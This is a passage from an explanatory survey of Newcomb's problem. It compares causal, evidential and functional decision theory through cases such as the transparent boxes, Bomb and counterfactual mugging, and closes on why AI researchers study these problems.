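When the agent can see what is in both boxes, CDT still recommends taking both. So does EDT, because the choice no longer gives the agent any evidence about the contents, and taking both pays $1,000 more. A good predictor foresees this choice, so followers of both theories usually find the first box empty and leave with $1,000. People who would take only the first box, even when they can see a million in it, usually find the million. If greater wealth showed greater rationality, these people would be more rational than evidentialists. According to functional decision theory, they choose correctly, but evidentialists generally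 disagree.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica responds to the transparent case as Ahmed does, by arguing that a comparison of winnings is fair only between people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Two people facing a closed box have the same evidence, but when the box is transparent, one may see a million dollars and the other an empty box.

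This answer keeps the argument from proving too much, but Chloe objects that it doesn't explain why fairness requires equal evidence rather than equal money on the table. Neal separately doubts the example because no predictor could be reliable about every possible player. Someone who resolves to take one box if the million is missing and both if it is present will falsify any forecast.

### Equal opportunities

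A fairer test would give everyone the same chance of finding money. Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which evidentialists do worse. Ahmed and Price objected that the case was subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong set of acts. Wells agreed that the case failed and devised another.

In Wells's case, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either free or for a pointless payment of $3,000. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay, and has set a light accordingly:

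- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the forecast was "pay", the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tossed a coin to set the light.

Looking at the light costs nothing, but avoiding the sight of it costs $2,000. With a perfect predictor, the news values are as follows.

| What the agent knows | Paying $3,000 for the box | Taking it free |
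|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Has not looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

When the light is on, paying is a sign that the box holds the cheque, because the light would be off if the box held the bill and the forecast was "pay". Taking the box free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill. When the light is off, taking the box free is a sure sign of the bill, while paying leaves a one-in-three chance of the cheque. So evidentialists who look will pay $3,000 whatever they see. They know this beforehand and want to avoid it, so they spend $2,000 not to look and then take the box free, losing $1,000 on average. Causal theorists look, take the box free in either case and gain $1,000 on average, although the coin gives both groups the same odds.

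An evidentialist might say that evidential theorists do worse because they cannot commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells answers that causal theorists cannot commit in advance either, yet they do better.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells had not described a single decision problem in which his claim holds. Ahmed derived four problems from the example and argued that evidentialists do at least as well as causal theorists in each. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson takes part of Ahmed's complaint to be that the two kinds of agent are in different positions at the first stage, because they have different evidence about what they will do at the second. Weatherson points out that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a committed two-boxer expects an empty box and a committed one-boxer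 expects a full one. If such differences make the comparison unfair, they also undermine the original argument against CDT.

Gallow's Chloe still links riches to rationality, but she judges a choice by how much money it adds compared with the alternative, not by how much the agent ends up with. With a 90 percent accurate predictor, two-boxers have an average of $101,000 available and take all of it, while one-boxers have an average of $901,000 available and leave $1,000 behind.

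This standard has an awkward consequence. Suppose envelope Y holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if a 90 percent accurate predictor predicted that the agent would take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X average $10 and could have had $20 by taking Y, so they waste $10. People who take Y get $20 and could have averaged $90 by taking X, so they waste $70. Chloe therefore recommends X, although she expects to finish with half as much money as Erica. Erica calls this silly, and neither convinces the other.

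Weatherson used a causal theory of this kind to build a case that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon hears the announcement and guesses the coin. The demon has already predicted the chooser's plan for heads and for tails, and guesses at random if the announcement is uninformative or surprising. The chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
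|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone announces "up" on heads. On tails, an evidentialist announces "down", because an expected "down" is worth 44 and an expected "up" is worth an average of 34. The announcement then always reveals how the coin landed, so the chooser gets 40 on heads, never 400, and averages 42 overall. Gallow's theory recommends "up" on tails too, because "up" is better by 12 if the demon expected it, whereas "down" is better by only 4 if the demon expected that. The demon then learns nothing from the announcement, and the chooser averages 127.

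If the 400 were any positive number below 60, the evidentialist would do better instead. Yet that payoff arises only on heads, where the two theories agree. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, since whether it supports or counts against their theory depends on a number that has no bearing on the choice in dispute. He does not conclude that EDT is false, and he allows that people who evaluate whole plans can still use the argument.

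### Betting on the laws of nature

Ahmed's wider case against CDT does not depend on comparing agents' winnings. His book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) describes bets on the past and on the laws of nature in which CDT seems to go wrong without any human or supernatural predictor. Adam Elga combined two of these bets in 2022, and Fusco sets out the result.

Suppose you are nearly certain of a deterministic physical theory, D. You may raise your hand or keep it down, and you face one of two bets.

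| | Raise your hand | Keep it down |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $100 if D is true | $100 if D is false |
| Second bet | $1,000,000 if H is true | $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 |

H is the proposition that the distant past was in a state that, according to D, leads to your raising your hand now. It seems you should raise your hand in the first bet, because you believe D. The second bet is Newcomb's problem, with the distant past in place of the opaque box. CDT recommends keeping your hand down, since you cannot affect the past. EDT recommends raising it in both bets, because doing so is strong evidence for H.

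CDT also holds the past fixed in the first bet, and this causes the trouble. Suppose D has probability 0.9 on the supposition that you raise your hand. If you raise it and D is true, H must be true, so H has probability at least 0.9. If the past does not depend on your hand, H is just as probable on the supposition that you keep your hand down. But if H is true and your hand stays down, D is false. So on that supposition D is false with probability at least 0.9, and betting against a theory you firmly believe looks at least as good as betting on it. An evidentialist avoids this by letting the probability of H vary with the act.

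Fusco replies that an agent's credences may change between the two bets. The prizes influence what the agent is inclined to do, and that inclination changes what the agent thinks D predicts. Someone offered the first bet can become confident of raising a hand, and so of H, while someone offered the second becomes confident of keeping it down, and so doubts H. Elga showed that no single set of credences supports both causal verdicts, but two people who started with the same credences might no longer share them when they act.

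The reply works better against Elga's two-bet argument than against the calculation above, which uses one bet and one set of credences. To prefer raising a hand in the first bet, the agent must still treat the laws as more secure than the past. Fusco declines to say whether the laws or the past would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and holds that a causal theorist can give practical advice without settling this. James Joyce argues instead that if D is true, one of the two acts is physically impossible, so the agent has no real choice. He concludes that the agent should consider only the possibilities in which D is false. In the first bet alone, that would mean keeping the hand down, which Ahmed and Elga find absurd.

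### One-boxing with causes and counterfactuals

Some one-boxers reason with counterfactuals such as "if I took both boxes" but dispute how to read them. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, uses a backtracking reading, on which the past forecast varies with the supposed act. On this reading, if you took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and the opaque box would be empty. The counterfactual probabilities then match the conditional ones, so Stalnaker's formula favours one-boxing, as EDT does.

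Lewis accepted that counterfactuals can be given a backtracking reading, but found only the ordinary reading persuasive as a guide to action. When people ask what would happen if they did something, they normally hold the past fixed. A backtracking counterfactual describes what the act would show about the past. Using it here seems to bring back evidential reasoning under another name, so Horgan needs an independent reason for preferring it.

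In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) argue that causal theorists face a dilemma once they admit that declining the $1,000 might properly be judged a cause of the million. If it is a cause, CDT also recommends one-boxing. A causal theorist can reply that Nozick excluded backward causation, but this settles the matter only if we can identify causes independently of what it makes sense to choose.

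According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2011 that the effective decision comes before the forecast, even if the agent has not yet thought about the problem. On this view, later deliberation only reveals a view the agent already held. The decision to one-box can then cause the forecast without any backward causation, and a causal reasoner has every reason to make it. Neal objects that people do change their minds when they think. Someone who initially favours one box may meet a new argument and take two, and it is hard to see how that decision could have been complete beforehand.

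Neal's own answer depends on how the predictor works. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, reading and diet. A predictor uses some of these differences to forecast choices with 80 percent accuracy. The player does not know which traits matter or which choice they make more likely. Neal argues that a player who knew the full causal story, whatever it was, would be right to take both boxes, and that a player who does not know it is therefore right to do the same.

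He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require something else, a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, players cannot tell whether they are the real person or the copy. For the real person, one-boxing loses $1,000. For the copy, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With an even chance of being either, and equal concern for the real person's winnings in both cases, the causal gain from one-boxing is:

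½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

In the only kind of case that fits the description of an almost infallible predictor, causal decision theory also recommends taking one box. Neal infers from this that the strong intuition in favor of one-boxing with such a predictor is no evidence against the theory.

The calculation assumes that a copy would be conscious and would care about the real player. Neal bases the first assumption on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Without the second, the copy would have no stake in the outcome, and CDT would again recommend two boxes. The most serious objection is that this may no longer be Newcomb's problem. Players who might be the simulation cannot be sure that the boxes' contents are already fixed, and Neal admits that this could count as breaking the rules. His result therefore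 gives little support to one-boxers who want to leave the thousand even when they know that the money is already in place.

### Nozick's compromise

Nozick returned to the problem in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He had noticed that people's answers depend on the stakes. Many two-boxers would leave a single dollar behind, and many one-boxers would take both boxes if the transparent one held nearly as much as the opaque one might. He took this as a sign that few people rely entirely on one principle, and he proposed that agents maximize a weighted sum, which he called decision value:

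Decision value = (causal weight × U) + (evidential weight × V) + (symbolic weight × symbolic value)

Symbolic value is what an act is worth because of what it stands for, such as being a trustworthy person. We can set it aside for now and consider someone who gives U a weight of 0.9 and V a weight of 0.1 and faces a 90 percent accurate predictor.

| Sure prize | Large prize | Weighted evidential lead of one-boxing | Weighted causal lead of two-boxing | Verdict |
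|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 79,900 | 900 | One box |
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 | Two boxes |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 700 | 900 | Two boxes |

Taken separately, EDT favours taking one box in all three rows and CDT favours taking two. The combined verdict changes when the sure prize rises to $100,000 or the large prize falls to $10,000. A difference in symbolic value could also change the verdict in either direction when the case is close.

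At the original stakes, if the causal and evidential weights add up to one, the compromise recommends one-boxing whenever the evidential weight is above 0.00125. A person could be almost wholly persuaded by causal theory and still have to leave the thousand behind. Causal theorists have little reason to accept a mixture that recommends one-boxing on so small an evidential weight, especially if they think news value deserves no weight where it differs from U.

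Nozick meant the weights to reflect both uncertainty about which theory is correct and the legitimate force he thought each principle had of its own. But he gave no rule for setting them, and the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy do not determine them. Two people who agree on those numbers could still choose differently because they weight the principles differently.

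## Judging the policy or the algorithm instead of the act

### Binding oneself in advance

CDT, EDT and Nozick's mixture of the two all evaluate the act at the moment of choice. Some one-boxers instead evaluate the plan the agent is carrying out, or the procedure that produces the decision. People often reach this view without any theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were evidentialists. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also favoured one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They thought that committing to one box makes the million likely.

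Causal theorists accept part of this. If an agent can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, CDT recommends doing so, because the binding helps cause the million to be in the box. At that stage, the causal and evidential calculations give the same figures. Schwarz points out that binding in this sense turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

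The smoking case has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, but the two cases differ when we judge policies instead of acts. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine offering a causal theorist two binding commitments, one to take a single box and one to give up smoking. Both take effect before the forecast is made and before any cancer develops. She would gladly accept the first but refuse the second, because it would deprive her of a pleasure without lowering her risk of cancer.

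David Gauthier and Edward McClennen went further than causal theorists. Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is generally rational to act on it. McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the best plan and carries it out even if a fresh calculation would favour dropping it. A resolute agent who plans to one-box needs no lock or penalty to make her take only one box. But she must already have a plan, and Nozick's player starts deliberating only after the boxes are full. To apply to that player, the view has to cover plans she would have made if she had thought about the problem in time.

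Derek Parfit objected that a useful disposition can produce a foolish act. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* retells one of Parfit's examples. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe complies, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, which everyone can also see. Tom then leaves Joe alone until a mental glitch makes him threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat and both die. Taking the pill was sensible, but Chappell concludes that ignoring this threat was disastrous, and that the value of a disposition does not settle whether acting on it is rational.

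### "Rational agents should win"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected that separation in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), writing that "Rational agents should WIN". He thought decision theorists should start with the agents who leave with the most money and revise their idea of what is reasonable to fit, instead of starting with an idea of what is reasonable and explaining away its poor results.

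This resembles the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, to which Lewis replied that the predictor had rewarded irrationality in advance. Yudkowsky adds a test for when that reply works. Someone might pay only people with a certain gene, or only people who pick the last option in alphabetical order because it comes last. Ending up poorer than those people would not show that one had chosen badly. Newcomb's predictor, however, pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, so a two-boxer could have had the million just by being someone who chooses differently.

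Yudkowsky aimed the test at a passage by James Joyce, in which a two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she wishes she were like the one-boxer Irene. Joyce says that Rachel is wishing for Irene's options and can consistently think Irene chose badly. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel lacks those options only because she is disposed to choose differently. He argues that nobody should claim to be more rational than another person while envying that person's mere choice, and advises such a person to "just do the act you envy".

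Chappell denies that Rachel envies Irene's choice. Rachel would most like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor examines her, and then to surprise everyone by taking both boxes, though this would almost never work against a good predictor. She would not trade her act for Irene's if the contents of her box stayed the same. She has reason to envy Irene's choice only if choosing differently would bring a different forecast, and that is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky's principle therefore needs a theory that explains how a different choice could bring a different forecast without backward causation.

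### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's own attempt was timeless decision theory, in which the agent treats her decision as the output of a computation and asks what would happen if that computation had a different output. An accurate predictor has modelled the same computation, so a different output would change both her act and the forecast.

A timeless agent still begins by updating her beliefs on what she has observed, and this can cost her money. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he pays the agent $10,000 if he predicts that she would have given him $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the $100. An agent who takes the result as settled expects only to lose money by paying. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, has the agent choose the policy that looks best by her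 beliefs before any observation. By those beliefs, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so she hands over the money.

Functional decision theory (FDT) puts the idea of varying a computation into the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal reasoning. The equation that Yudkowsky and Soares give amounts to this:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

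- P is the agent's probability distribution over the ways the world might be.
- G is a graph of what depends on what. It includes the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical events.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is one of the available actions.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- do(...) sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it in the graph, leaving the rest alone.

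FDT appears on both sides of the definition, but on the right it is only a variable in the agent's model for an output she has not yet worked out, so the definition is not viciously circular. A CDT agent instead sets the variable for her physical act, and in her graph the forecast does not depend on that act. She also updates P on what she observes, while an FDT agent's observations only determine which output variable she sets.

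Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate. Setting the function's output to "one box" makes the agent take one box and makes the opaque box 99 percent likely to be full, because the forecast depends on the same function. That is worth $990,000. Setting the output to "two boxes" makes the opaque box 99 percent likely to be empty and is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the agent one-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who imagines one calculator giving an answer other than 7336 to 6288 + 1048 should imagine the other's answer changing too. No signal passes between the calculators, and none passes back in time from the choice to the forecast.

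EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories disagree when a correlation does not come from a computation of the agent's decision. A gene that causes cancer does not model anybody's reasoning, so an FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking problem confused and prefer a case of blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. But paying does nothing about termites and only means that the letter reaches her when the house is sound, so CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. Eells's tickle defence does not help EDT here, because an EDT agent would pay even with perfect knowledge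 of her own desires.

### Leaving a thousand dollars in plain sight

The theories differ most when both boxes are transparent. An FDT agent who sees the million compares her options by setting the variable for her output on seeing a full box, without revising P to rule out an empty one. If she would take both boxes on finding the million missing, the figures for a 99 percent accurate predictor are as follows.

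| What she does if she sees the million | Forecast correct (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only that box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

She leaves the $1,000, although she can see that taking it would cost her nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this with a problem from Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot make him pay, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once he is in the city, he gains nothing by paying, and CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. A man who knows he would follow that advice cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves him behind. Many people think he should pay, yet think it absurd to leave the visible thousand in Newcomb's Problem. The two problems have the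 same structure, with the rescue in place of the million. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people react differently because the desert is vivid, or because they feel the man owes his rescuer something. If the sense of debt explains it, the example supports FDT less than it seems to, since a causal theorist who cares about keeping promises will also pay.

The equation above selects an action for one observation at a time. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that selects a whole policy, and that the choice makes no difference to the problems in their paper. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a case where it does. A thousand identical agents each know their own serial number and cannot communicate. If at least one pays $1 to volunteer, every non-volunteer receives $1 million, while volunteers get nothing. Agents who all select the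 same policy can designate one number to volunteer, which gives the best available result. An agent who treats each observation separately would probably never volunteer. The scheme works only if every agent breaks the tie between equally good policies in the same way. An agent who already knows that hers is the designated number has no selfish reason to adopt FDT.

### The bomb

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill illustrated the objection to such policies with an extreme case, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* retells. You must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but you can see that it contains a live bomb, which will kill you. A predictor put the bomb there because he forecast that you would take Right on seeing it. If he had forecast Left, he would have put nothing in that box. He errs once in a trillion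 trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, you are happy, and no one will ever predict you again.

FDT recommends Left. Someone whose policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying and otherwise pays nothing, while someone whose policy is to take Right almost always pays $100. Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than about 10²⁶ dollars. But you can already see the bomb, so you know that if you take Left, this is the rare case in which the predictor was wrong, and you will die.

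Defenders reply that the policy should be judged across all the cases to which it applies. Out of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one sees a bomb, and the rest save $100 each. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same reasoning in a blackmail case. A blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000 unless she pays him $1,000, and he threatens only people he expects to pay. If he wrongly targets a refuser with probability 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent will therefore refuse even after she receives the threat, when she knows that he has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. She would pay if his error rate were above one in a thousand.

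This is a good argument for wanting to be such a person before the letter arrives, but Parfit could agree about the disposition and still call the act foolish. Defenders also cannot dismiss Bomb as unfair, because the outcome depends only on what the agent would do, which is their own standard for a fair problem. They have to accept that taking Left is rational. Readers who cannot accept this have a reason to deny that the best policy always determines the rational act.

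Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He asks why it should matter to a blackmail victim that refusers are seldom blackmailed, since she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid the threat. He also describes a problem in which FDT agents seem to do worse by their own measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father faced the same choice and used the same decision procedure. FDT recommends having children, because if the procedure recommended otherwise, he would probably never have been born. Among the people who face this choice, those who follow FDT are miserable and those who follow CDT are not.

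A defender can answer that this comparison omits everyone who was never born because a father declined. Whether to count them depends on how we score a decision theory, which the criterion of "winning" does not settle. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a precise definition of a fair problem. A game that punishes anyone who makes the choice FDT recommends depends only on behaviour, but it is plainly rigged against FDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that authors on all sides claim superior performance without saying how they measure it. He proposes asking how a population would fare if an outside intervention made everyone in it follow a given theory. In Newcomb's problem, the answer would then depend largely on whether the intervention came before or after the forecast, which brings back the original dispute.

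### Supposing that a computation gave a different answer

FDT also has a technical gap, which may be more serious than Bomb. A deterministic function that returns "one box" on a given input could not have returned anything else, so to evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to work out what would follow from something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for this. They assume that the graph G already contains the right dependencies, and they say that finding them is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They still describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical", since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

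That comparison covers claims whose truth is still unknown, but an FDT agent who has worked through Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that her function returns "one box". She must still have a definite view of what would follow if it did not. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), a post by the LessWrong writer jessicata, illustrates this difficulty with a robot that learns its own source code. The robot believes it can take action X or action Y, and takes X. Later it simulates the code and finds that the code leads to X. It is then unclear what the robot was considering when it considered Y.

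*A cat-belling problem for FDT*, posted by jessicata in October 2026, sharpened this into an argument that FDT is ill-defined. If a program halts with a certain output, standard mathematical theories that can describe computer programs can prove that it does. Supposing a different output therefore contradicts something provable, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". FDT needs a principled way to accept some of these consequences and reject others. jessicata argues that finding one is at least a hard philosophical problem, and personally thinks that the required counterfactuals do not exist. jessicata is criticizing the 2017 equation and explicitly sets aside timeless and updateless decision theory.

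*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a short story posted on the same forum a month later, shows why the gap has practical consequences. In the story, a customer sues a deterministic delivery robot that took an hour to make a 15-minute journey. The robot claims that the shorter route would have taken six hours. No observation can refute this, because the robot never took that route and never could have.

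Some defenders of FDT answer that every decision theory eventually faces this problem. A causal theorist who knows that she is a deterministic machine must also say what would happen if the machine did something it will not do. Researchers have also built small formal models in which an agent reasons about what it can prove about its own actions, and these agents behave roughly as FDT would require. But showing that other theories share the problem does not solve it, and FDT faces a harder version. A causal theorist needs to imagine only a different movement of the hand, with the past unchanged. An FDT agent must also know which other facts would change with the function's output, and the equation takes that information as given.

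### Why AI researchers took this up

Nobody can predict a person's choices almost perfectly, but a computer program can be copied, read line by line, or run in advance on the same choice, and anyone who does this is in the position of Newcomb's predictor. Two copies of one program can also face Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma in practice. Yudkowsky, who came to the subject from work on AI that can modify itself, observed in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that such a system can easily bind itself by rewriting its own code. If it began as a two-boxer and foresaw Newcomb's problem, it would turn itself into a one-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a CDT agent would do this only for predictions not yet made, and would still two-box wherever the predictor had already acted. They take this as a sign that a CDT agent would not endorse its own decision theory, while Joyce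 and some other causal theorists accept the inconsistency as rational.

The issue also arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The usual methods assume that the environment reacts to the program's actions, not to its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that programs which learn the value of each action can settle only on ratifiable policies in Newcomb-like environments, and so may miss the best policy. The paper's own program chooses the policy with the best worst case across a set of hypotheses. In a simulated Newcomb's problem, it found the most rewarding strategy and beat the classical agents. The program was a small proof of concept for problems with few outcomes.

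The evidence on language models is mostly about what they say, rather than how they act. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems. Some test understanding and have answers that every decision theorist would accept, while others ask for verdicts on cases where theorists disagree. Models differed widely in their verdicts, and those that understood the problems better tended to favour EDT. A model's answers to such questions are weak evidence of how it would act as an agent dealing with a copy of itself, or with someone who had already run it on the same choice.
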